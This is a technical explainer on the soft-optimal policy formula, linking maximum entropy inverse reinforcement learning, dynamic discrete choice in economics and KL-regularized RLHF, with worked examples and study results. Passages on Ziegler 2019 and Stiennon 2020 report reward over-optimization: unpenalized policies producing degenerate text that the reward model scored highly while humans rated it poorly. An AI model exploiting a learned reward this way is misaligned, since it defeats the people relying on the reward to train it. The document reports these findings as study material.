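# Soft-optimal policies in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and KL-regularized language model alignment

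## Rewards, policies and the formula that joins them

A soft-optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that trades expected reward against closeness to a reference rule. Its probability for each action is the reference's probability multiplied by the exponential of that action's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Two research fields use this formula for opposite purposes. In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2008, researchers observe behavior, assume that it follows the formula, and infer a reward that would account for it. In language model alignment, developers start from a reward, often one fitted to human judgments, and train the model toward the policy that the formula gives.

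The form is older than either use, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces its later appearances. Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) reached it independently in control theory, and Ziebart (2010) derived it for a reference that gives all actions equal probability. Language model researchers then largely rediscovered it.

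### Policies, rewards and comparisons

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. We can start by treating the prompt x as the situation and the whole response y as a single action. A reward r(x, y) is a number that scores the response, with higher numbers for better responses. It may come from a scoring network or from an automatic check that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

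Developers seldom ask people for such numbers directly. They show two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, and they use the Bradley-Terry model to connect the answers to a reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. These predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference methods, calls the reward scale-free for this reason. The term is a little loose, because doubling every reward does change the predictions, turning the 73% into 88%.

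The model is an assumption about people's preferences, which do not always fit it. Some disagreement between annotators is harmless, since the model predicts probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% in one early project and 72% in another. Disagreement that follows a pattern is worse. Raheja and Pochhi point out that preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no assignment of rewards can reproduce. They also cite a result showing that when annotators have different tastes, pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix of tastes, and researchers would need rankings of three or more responses.

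Two more quantities complete the vocabulary. The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how spread out it is. It is zero when one response has all the probability, and log k when k responses share it equally. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Here π_ref is the reference policy, which for a language model is usually the model before preference training. If a policy always produces one particular response, and the reference gives that response probability 0.1, the divergence is log 10, about 2.30. If the reference gives it probability 0, the divergence is infinite. Swapping the two arguments generally changes the value.

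### The one-step problem

The objective that both fields share, in its simplest version, is to choose π so as to maximize

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

with the expectation taken over responses drawn from π, and the prompt left out of the notation. The positive number β, the temperature, fixes how much reward a given departure from the reference must bring in to be worthwhile. Without the second term, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse is no fault of the reward: even a perfect reward and perfect search would leave a model that could produce only one text.

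With the penalty in place, the solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Z, the partition function, is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. One can find this solution with calculus, but Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, take a shorter way. They write the answer down first and then measure how far any other policy lies from it. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Put this into the divergence of an arbitrary policy π from π*:

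KL(π‖π*) = E[log π(y) − log π*(y)]

= E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)] − E[r(y)]/β + log Z

= KL(π‖π_ref) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z.

Multiplying by −β and rearranging turns the objective into

J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z.

The second term does not depend on π. The first is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z. The only condition is that Z be finite, which holds whenever rewards have an upper limit. The proof uses only algebra and the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative. Dymetman shows that the same fact yields a group of related results that textbooks prove with more advanced methods.

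In the rewritten objective, any policy π falls short of the best value by exactly β KL(π‖π*). *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) states this identity for language model training, where π is limited to policies the network can express. Raising the objective then means reducing the network's KL divergence from π*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for tuning language models, but the algebra can't settle this because both descriptions have the same optimum.

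The older, maximum entropy version drops out as a special case. If the reference gives each of k responses probability 1/k, then log π_ref(y) = −log k for every response, and

KL(π‖π_ref) = log k − H(π).

When the reference policy is uniform over k responses, the KL-regularized objective becomes E[r(y)] + β H(π) − β log k. The last term is constant, so penalizing divergence from the reference is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus, and the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(y)/β).

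### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, so the worst response is the most likely under the reference. At β = 1 the weights are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. They sum to Z = 1.983. Dividing each weight by Z gives the probabilities in the table, which also shows the results for other settings.

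| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Optimum, β = 10 | 0.671 | 0.212 | 0.117 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Optimum with uniform reference, β = 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |

At β = 1, the worst response is still more likely than the second-best one, because the probabilities of a soft-optimal policy depend on the reference policy as well as the reward. They don't generally rank responses by reward, although they do when the reference is uniform.

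We can check the identity in this example. At β = 1 the best value is log 1.983, or 0.684. The unchanged reference has expected reward 0.4 and no penalty, so it falls short by 0.284. Always giving the third response has reward 2 and a penalty of 2.303, for a value of −0.303. This is worse than not training at all and falls short of the best value by 0.987. Each shortfall equals that policy's divergence from π*.

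Comparing two responses removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two consequences from this ratio. First, the odds between two responses grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which they give as an example of weak regularization, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Second, two responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds whatever β is. So if training makes a model's output less varied, the optimizer may have found exactly what the objective specifies.

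As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and π* approaches the reference; it is already close in the row for β = 10. As β shrinks toward 0, π* concentrates on the response with the highest reward, if there is only one. If several responses tie for the highest reward, π* approaches the reference conditioned on the response being one of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this for rewards of 0 and 1. If the rewards in the example are changed to 0, 1 and 1, the limit is 0, 2/3 and 1/3. A small positive β therefore differs from β = 0, where every distribution over the tied responses scores the same and the optimum is not unique.

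If a network can't represent π* exactly, training may favor a less varied policy. Dymetman gives an example with five responses, three of them correct. Conditioned on correctness, the reference model gives those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One imperfect policy nearly reproduces these proportions but is correct only 93% of the time. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 0.88 of its probability on a single response. When β is small enough (below about 0.064, calculated from the example's numbers), the second policy scores higher because its advantage in correctness outweighs its larger KL penalty. Dymetman supports this toy example with a small experiment, but it remains unclear how much of the lost variety in real models this mechanism explains.

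### Several steps

A response is a sequence of decisions. Let s be the state (for a language model, the text so far), a the action, and s' the state that follows. The policy now receives a reward at every step and a KL penalty at every state it passes through. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) solves this problem backwards from the last decision. That decision is a one-step problem, and its best value is β log Z for the state where it is made. Adding this value to the reward for reaching that state makes the previous decision a one-step problem too, and the same argument repeats back to the first decision. Three equations express the result.

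Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')

The soft Q-function is the reward for an action plus the best achievable value of whatever comes after it.

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

The soft value is β log Z for the one-step problem at s, with Q replacing the reward and the sum in Z taken over actions. It is zero once the text has ended.

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

The optimal policy is the one-step formula again, with V doing the normalizing.

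If the next state is uncertain, an average of V over next states replaces V(s'). In text generation the next state is certain, because appending a token to a text has only one outcome. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) give the equations for a uniform reference in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. They note that V approaches an ordinary maximum over actions as the temperature goes to zero, which recovers standard reinforcement learning.

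Q − V is the soft advantage. It equals β times the log-ratio of π* to π_ref, by the third equation, so every action's advantage can be computed from its probabilities under the two policies. The equations keep the reference outside Q, as Schulman and colleagues do. Adding β log π_ref to the reward instead would not change the policy, but it would change the meaning of Q. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same form for language models that act over many steps.

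The same three responses can be split into tokens. The first is the single token A, the second is B, C, and the third is B, D, with the reward arriving at the last token. The reference starts with A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and after B it chooses C with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3. At β = 1, the value of the state after B is log(2/3 × e + 1/3 × e²) = 1.453. At the start, Q is 0 for A and 1.453 for B, and V is 0.684, the same log Z as before. The optimal policy starts with B with probability 0.647, then chooses C with probability 0.424 and D with probability 0.576. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373 for the three responses, the same distribution as choosing whole responses.

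The exact formula for the shortfall also carries over. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves that a policy falls short of the best value by β times its KL divergence from π*, summed over the states that the policy itself visits. For the reference policy in this example, the first token contributes 0.249 and the second 0.036, which add up to the 0.284 found earlier, apart from rounding.

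### Two directions

Someone who has a reward can use the formula to get a policy. This is control, and it is what preference training of language models does after fitting a reward. Someone who has a policy, or samples of its behavior, can run the formula the other way, which is inference. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe planning and inverse reinforcement learning as one model with the roles reversed: planning draws samples for a given reward, and inverse reinforcement learning fits the reward to given samples. Solving the one-step formula for the reward gives

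r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Applying this to the policy 0.353, 0.274, 0.373, with the right reference and β = 1, gives log-ratios of −0.684, 0.316 and 1.316. The true rewards were 0, 1 and 2, so the log-ratios recover the differences between rewards exactly and are missing only the constant log Z. Comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model depend only on reward differences, so the constant doesn't affect them. Direct preference optimization, a training method from 2023, builds on this.

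Recovering the rewards requires knowing the reference policy and β. An observer who assumed a uniform reference would wrongly rank the first response's reward above the second's. An observer with the right reference who assumed β = 0.5 would get the order right but estimate every difference at half its true size. Over several steps, the log-ratio of an action gives its advantage, which also depends on later rewards. In the token example, B has a log-ratio of 0.768 although its own reward is zero. As Dai and Du note, recovering the reward of a single step requires the first equation and therefore the state values.

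A more basic difficulty is that the formula fits almost any policy. If a policy and a reference both give every response some probability, the policy is soft-optimal for the reward r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), with Z equal to 1, even if it was never trained on a reward. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) establishes a one-to-one correspondence between models that generate token by token and models that score whole sequences, and identifies it as a special case of the multi-step equations above. Anything we learn from a log-ratio about what people want, or about what a model will do in a new situation, must therefore come from the data, the training procedure or an assumption about how the behavior arose, rather than from the formula itself.

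## Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, 2008 to 2010

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to machine learning in 2000. The problem has too many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every choice optimal, so it fits any driver's recorded routes, and many less trivial rewards fit them too. Pieter Abbeel and Ng partly avoided this difficulty in 2004. They described each path τ by a list of features f(τ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum θ·f(τ) with unknown weights θ. If a learner's average feature counts equal the expert's, the two earn the same average reward whatever the weights are, so the learner can aim to match feature counts without knowing the reward.

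Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that feature matching is also ambiguous, because many distributions over paths have the same average feature counts. Suppose three routes to work include 0, 1 and 2 miles of motorway, and a driver's trips average 1.5 miles of it. The driver might split trips equally between the routes with 1 and 2 miles, or take the route with 2 miles on three-quarters of trips and the route with none on the rest.

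| | 0 miles | 1 mile | 2 miles | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mix | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Second mix | 0.250 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.562 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 | 0.901 |

The first mix implies that the driver never avoids the motorway, and the second that the driver never takes the middle route, but an average of 1.5 miles supports neither claim. Ziebart and colleagues used a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that satisfy the known constraints.

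To find that distribution, we maximize −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), with a multiplier θ for each feature constraint and one more multiplier to keep the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivative for each path to zero gives log P(τ) = θ·f(τ) + constant, so

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ).

The multipliers are the reward weights, and the result is the soft-optimal formula with β = 1 and equal weight on every path. In the example, θ is 0.834, so each extra mile of motorway multiplies a route's probability by 2.30. The shortfall identity for the one-step problem confirms that this solution has the highest entropy of any distribution that matches the features. Any other such distribution has the same expected reward, so its shortfall, which equals its KL divergence from the optimum, must come entirely from lower entropy. For the first mix, the KL divergence from the bottom row and the difference in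 entropy are both 0.208.

In practice one fits θ by maximum likelihood, which gives the same distribution. The gradient is the observed average feature counts minus the model's, so if the model's routes use too little motorway, the motorway weight goes up. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the problem is convex, so following the gradient leads to the best fit. Listing every path through a city would take too long, so Ziebart and colleagues computed Z backwards from the destination, state by state. The probability of an action is its share of Z at that state. Log Z is the soft value V, so the 2008 algorithm already contained a soft-optimal policy for each junction.

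### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The traces covered 12 weeks, more than 3,000 hours and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible transitions between them. After fitting the traces to the map and splitting them at long stops, the researchers had about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest, and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

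The model described each path with 22 features: miles driven on each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and counts of five kinds of transition, from straight on to hard left. It used the same feature weights for every trip, even though destinations differed. To save time and limit loops, the researchers considered only a class of reasonably good paths when fitting the model, instead of all possible paths.

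The researchers compared maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with three other methods, using each to predict the route of a withheld trip from its start and end. The first predicted the fastest route based on expected travel times. The second, maximum margin planning, dates from 2006 and looks for weights under which the demonstrated route beats the alternatives by a clear margin. It works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. The third, an action-based model, makes the probability of each turn proportional to exp(Q*), where Q* is the value of the single best route after that turn. The researchers scored this model twice, on its most likely path and on the lowest-cost path under its learned weights.

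| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips matched for at least 90% of distance | Average log-probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

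The improvements were statistically significant, though the lead over the best rival in shared distance was only about one percentage point. The last column shows a larger difference. The gap of 1.06 in log-probability means that the maximum entropy model typically gave the driver's actual route almost three times the probability that the action-based model did. This matters for uses that need a whole distribution, such as predicting a driver's destination. Ziebart and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict which of five destinations a driver was heading for from the first part of the trip.

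All these scores measure prediction, and the study did not ask drivers what they cared about. It therefore provides more support for the fitted weights as a summary of route choice than as a record of preferences. A good summary is enough for many applications. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a much larger descendant of this model at Google Maps, which fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

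### When outcomes are random

A driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left, but a pilot in gusty wind is less certain where a turn will lead. The 2008 paper approximated such cases by multiplying the weight of each path by the probability of the random outcomes along it, assuming that randomness has little effect on behavior.

The approximation can overvalue risky actions because it exponentiates rewards before averaging them, which magnifies lucky outcomes. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 or −2 with equal probability. The safe action has weight e, or 2.72. Under the approximation, the risky one has weight ½e² + ½e⁻², or 3.76, so the model predicts that people will choose it 58% of the time, even though its average reward is 0.

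Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the fault to the kind of entropy involved. Ordinary conditional entropy measures the uncertainty of a sequence of actions given the whole sequence of states, including states that come later. Someone choosing an action doesn't yet know those later states. The 2010 paper therefore maximizes causal entropy, the sum over time of the uncertainty in each action given only the states and actions so far:

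H(A₁) + H(A₂) + …, where H(A_t) is conditional on S₁, …, S_t and A₁, …, A_{t−1}.

The feature-matching constraint is unchanged, and the probabilities of random outcomes are fixed in advance, so the optimization can change only the policy. Repeating the derivation with Lagrange multipliers gives the multi-step equations from the previous section at β = 1, with V averaged over next states and a weight of one on every action. The averaging now happens before the exponential. In the example, Q is 0 for the gamble and 1 for the safe action, and the predicted chance of gambling falls to 27%. Ziebart and colleagues also proved a guarantee that the older approach lacks. Among all predictors given the average features and the dynamics, theirs has the smallest worst-case log loss, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what happens.

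They compared the two versions in a simulated chase. Three agents moved on a four-by-four grid, each with its own probability of a move succeeding and its own preference for being near or away from the others. Across six such settings, the causal model predicted the agents' next actions consistently better. The agents followed optimal policies with randomly varied planning horizons, so they were not designed to fit the causal model exactly. However, they planned with the correct probabilities, which the older model misrepresents. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the correction matters for people, who may misjudge probabilities.

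The older trajectory model differs from the causal model by a term, log P(s'|s,a), that acts as a penalty for steering toward a chosen outcome. When only one next state is possible, its probability is 1 and the penalty is zero, so the two models agree when transitions are deterministic. Text generation has deterministic transitions, so a distribution over whole responses and a policy over tokens can describe the same optimum.

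### The prior inside the entropy

Maximum entropy implicitly includes a reference policy. As in the one-step problem, rewarding entropy is the same as penalizing departures from a uniform choice among the k available actions and adding a bonus of log k, now at each decision. If every state offers the same number of actions and every path has the same number of decisions, the total bonus is the same for every path and we can ignore it. The reference policy is then uniform over actions.

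The log k bonus affects how probability is divided among routes on a road map. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues described three equally good routes from A to B, one separate from the start and two that share a first road before dividing. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third of the probability. The action-based model gives the separate route 50% and the others 25% each. They criticize this split for penalizing routes with an extra fork. Yet a KL penalty toward a uniform choice at each junction, without the bonus, gives the same split, because the optimal policy equals the reference when rewards are equal. Whether the split is a mistake depends on whether drivers with no preference would choose evenly among routes or among turns, which can't be determined from the entropy principle alone.

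Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the prior explicit. They minimized the KL divergence from a baseline distribution Q(τ) over paths, subject to approximate feature matching, and obtained

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ).

The baseline distribution over paths combines a baseline policy with the environment's unknown dynamics, but the dynamics cancel in the gradient estimate from sampled paths. The method therefore needs samples but no model of how actions lead to outcomes. On a 50-by-50 grid with unreliable moves and ten demonstrations, it learned a reward close to the expert's, while a maximum entropy method that first had to estimate the dynamics missed the high reward at the goal. Because the formula reweights whole paths, including the effects of chance, it keeps the 2008 approximation's optimism when outcomes are random. The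 method notably extended the earlier formula by allowing any baseline policy in place of the uniform one.

### The same policy in economics

Economists had derived the same choice probabilities two decades earlier without using entropy. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month which engines to replace. Rust had ten years of mileage and replacement records for 104 buses and wanted to infer the costs behind Zurcher's decisions. In a footnote, he calls this the "inverse" of the usual problem, which is to find the best policy when the costs are known.

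The simplest theory predicts a single threshold: replace the engine once its mileage passes a certain point. In the company's records, mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300. Rust's explanation was that Zurcher knew things about each bus that the records left out. The model adds a random shock ε(a) to the value of each action, which the decision maker sees and the economist does not. Zurcher always takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a), so his behavior is exactly optimal and merely looks random from outside. If the shocks are independent and follow the extreme value (Gumbel) distribution with scale σ, the probability of each action is

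π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/σ),

and the expected value of the best action is σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), up to a constant. Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice. The shock scale plays the part of the temperature, and the soft value reappears as the average of a maximum. Even the entropy bonus has a counterpart, since the average shock attached to the chosen action equals σ times the entropy of the policy.

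Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the two models give the same distribution of states and actions for the same reward, so choice data can't distinguish them. But in one model a person values randomness for its own sake, while in the other a person responds to circumstances nobody recorded. Rawat and Rust find the first hard to motivate as economics. Choice data also can't determine the scale of the rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that doubling both the rewards and the temperature changes no probability, so researchers usually set the temperature to 1.

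Rust's estimation method had to solve Zurcher's entire decision problem again for every trial set of costs, at about four minutes per trial on an IBM PC. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, found a shortcut. They proved that, for a known distribution of shocks, one can invert the map from value differences to choice probabilities. With extreme value shocks the inverse is a log-odds:

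Q(s,a) − Q(s,a') = σ log(π(a|s)/π(a'|s)).

Their main example was couples deciding whether to be sterilized. If 90% of couples of a given age and family size decline in a given year, then the value of declining exceeds the value of accepting by log 9, or about 2.2 shock units. Sterilization ends all later decisions about births, so its value is easy to calculate, and adding 2.2 gives the value of declining. The economist doesn't have to work out the couples' plans for the following decades, because their choices already reflect those plans.

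This is an early example of recovering values from a policy, and it has the same form as a log-ratio with a uniform reference. It also has the same limits. The log-odds form depends on the assumed distribution of the shocks, and the result is a difference in Q, which combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows. The price Zurcher pays for a new engine doesn't depend on the old engine's mileage, but the probability that he replaces the old engine does, because an older engine is more likely to break down later.

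Rawat and Rust show that ignoring this can give misleading predictions when the environment changes. With σ = 1, an estimated reward of log π(a|s) fits any observed behavior, just as log-ratios do. It differs from the true reward by the discounted expected value of the next state minus the value of the current one. This change, called potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But under the estimated reward, the soft value is zero at every state for any transitions, so the model predicts that Zurcher would keep the same replacement schedule even if engines began to wear out twice as fast.

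To recover the true reward, economists usually assume they know the discount factor, the transitions, and the reward of one action in every state. The last assumption fixes the reward levels that behavior alone does not determine. If it is wrong, the model can mispredict the response to a change even though it still fits past behavior perfectly. Watching the same person in a second environment can help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments with sufficiently different transitions determine the reward up to a constant.

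## The pretrained model takes the place of the uniform prior, 2017 to 2022

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from a uniform prior over actions. That is reasonable for a driver choosing among three exits, but not for a language model, because most sequences of words aren't sentences. From 2017, researchers who used reinforcement learning to train sequence generators penalized them for departing from a pretrained model.

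### From melodies to instructions

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016; final version 2017) applied the idea, which control theorists call KL control, to melodies and molecules. For the melodies, a small network learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, and a frozen copy of it became the reference. The reward came from textbook rules of composition, such as staying in key and resolving leaps. The researchers knew these rules were incomplete, so they used the KL penalty to keep what the network had learned from real songs about aspects of music the rules left out.

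In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes fell in overly long runs of one note. Training cut that share to nearly zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. The researchers also trained a version on the rules alone. The frozen network assigned this version's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about the value each note would have if all 38 options were equally likely. So this version followed the rules better but had lost nearly everything learned from the songs.

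OpenAI researchers then applied the KL penalty to English text, with rewards learned from people's choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labelers four continuations of a passage and asked them to pick the most cheerful or the most vivid. They fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. The reference model for the penalty was GPT-2 after further training on books. When 5,000 choices were used, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vividness.

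Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the model's text within the range where the reward model is reliable. It is also part of the task, because the labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the reference model for coherence. They also trained a model without the penalty, using a classifier that scores how positive a product review is as the reward. This model answered different prompts with the same string, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" and which the classifier rated 99.97% positive.

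A coding error in the same project also separated the effects of the reward and the reference. It reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull toward natural language in place. Whatever the prompt, the reversed reward led the model to write sexually explicit text, which labelers had been told to rate lowest, while the reference kept the text fluent.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) changed the reference policy to a supervised model, fine-tuned on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and penalized departures from it. They wanted the penalty to prevent collapse onto a single kind of output and to keep summaries close to those in the reward model's training data. They then weakened the penalty in steps and asked labelers to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization,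 the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while labelers' actual preference fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment.

The most extreme policy they sampled from had a KL divergence of 250 from the reference, for summaries of at most 48 tokens. (The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. Ziegler and colleagues had aimed for 6 to 10 nats over 24 tokens.) Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics was "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Several other summaries also contained the misspelling "postponees". The summaries still conveyed the gist of each post, so this failure differed from the repeated string of 2019. The reward model had learned something about summaries, but its scores were unreliable for text so unlike its training data.

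Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT. Their three steps became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Contractors write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and supervised fine-tuning trains GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors rank between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learns from every pair in each ranking under the Bradley-Terry model.
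3. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, which limits the size of each update, trains the supervised model to raise the learned reward, minus a KL penalty at every token.

The reference is the supervised model from the first step, and Ouyang and colleagues say they added the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model. When they varied β and collected human ratings, β = 0 and β = 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

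Training had lowered scores on some standard tests, including two of reading comprehension. The researchers raised the penalty coefficient β to 100 times its usual value, with the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference, but scores on those two tests still did not fully recover, and reward dropped sharply. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked much better. The penalty was less effective, probably because the KL divergence averages over responses the current policy generates to the training prompts, so the penalty has little direct effect on how the model handles other kinds of text.

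It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the KL penalty and how much from stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. It cites a finding that, at the same divergence, training with the penalty gives a higher learned reward but no higher true reward. On this account, staying close to the reference still matters, but either a penalty or early stopping can achieve it.

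### Moving the reference into the reward

Jaques and colleagues described maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as KL control with a flat prior. The connection also runs the other way. Expanding the KL divergence in the one-step objective gives

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

= E[r(y)] + β E[log π_ref(y)] − β E[log π(y)]

= E[r(y) + β log π_ref(y)] + β H(π).

The last line is a maximum entropy objective with the reward r(y) + β log π_ref(y). Any KL-regularized problem is therefore a maximum entropy problem in which text that is likely under the reference earns extra reward. The table shows this for the three responses from the earlier example, at β = 1.

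| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Log of reference probability | −0.357 | −1.609 | −2.303 |
| Combined reward | −0.357 | −0.609 | −0.303 |
| Exponential of combined reward | 0.700 | 0.544 | 0.739 |
| Optimal probability | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 |

The exponentials are the same weights as before, so the optimal policy is the same. Unlike the original reward, the combined reward ranks the responses by their probability under that policy.

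In the multi-step case, each token's reward gains β log π_ref(a|s). The soft Q-function gains the same term, and the soft value V doesn't change, because π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β) equals exp((Q(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s))/β). The entropy term is essential. Jaques and colleagues tried a variant that added the log-probability to the reward but left out the entropy. Its optimal policy is deterministic, so they had to add randomness back when they generated melodies.

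They also compared two variants with the same optimal policy. Ψ-learning trains a network to output Q with the reference term included, while G-learning keeps the reference outside Q and multiplies it in afterwards. In their melodies, 0.6% of notes were out of key with Ψ-learning and 28.7% with G-learning, although the G-learning melodies were more probable under the reference. Two networks that only approximate the optimal policy can behave very differently.

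### What a uniform prior would reward

Starting from a uniform prior matters, even though any reference can be moved into the reward, because the reward must then contain everything the reference used to provide. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a uniform choice has an entropy of log 128,000, or about 11.8 nats per token. Over 100 tokens that comes to about 1,180 nats, and a maximum entropy objective adds β for each nat.

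A policy that writes sensible text by choosing evenly among ten suitable tokens at each step has an entropy of log 10, or 2.3 nats, per token and 230 nats over the response. The policy that writes random text therefore gets an entropy bonus about 950β larger. At β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, sensible text would need an average reward about 19 higher to compensate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 19 means odds of more than 100 million to one that the sensible text is preferred. A reward model fitted to comparisons between fluent responses has no random strings in its training data from which to learn such a gap.

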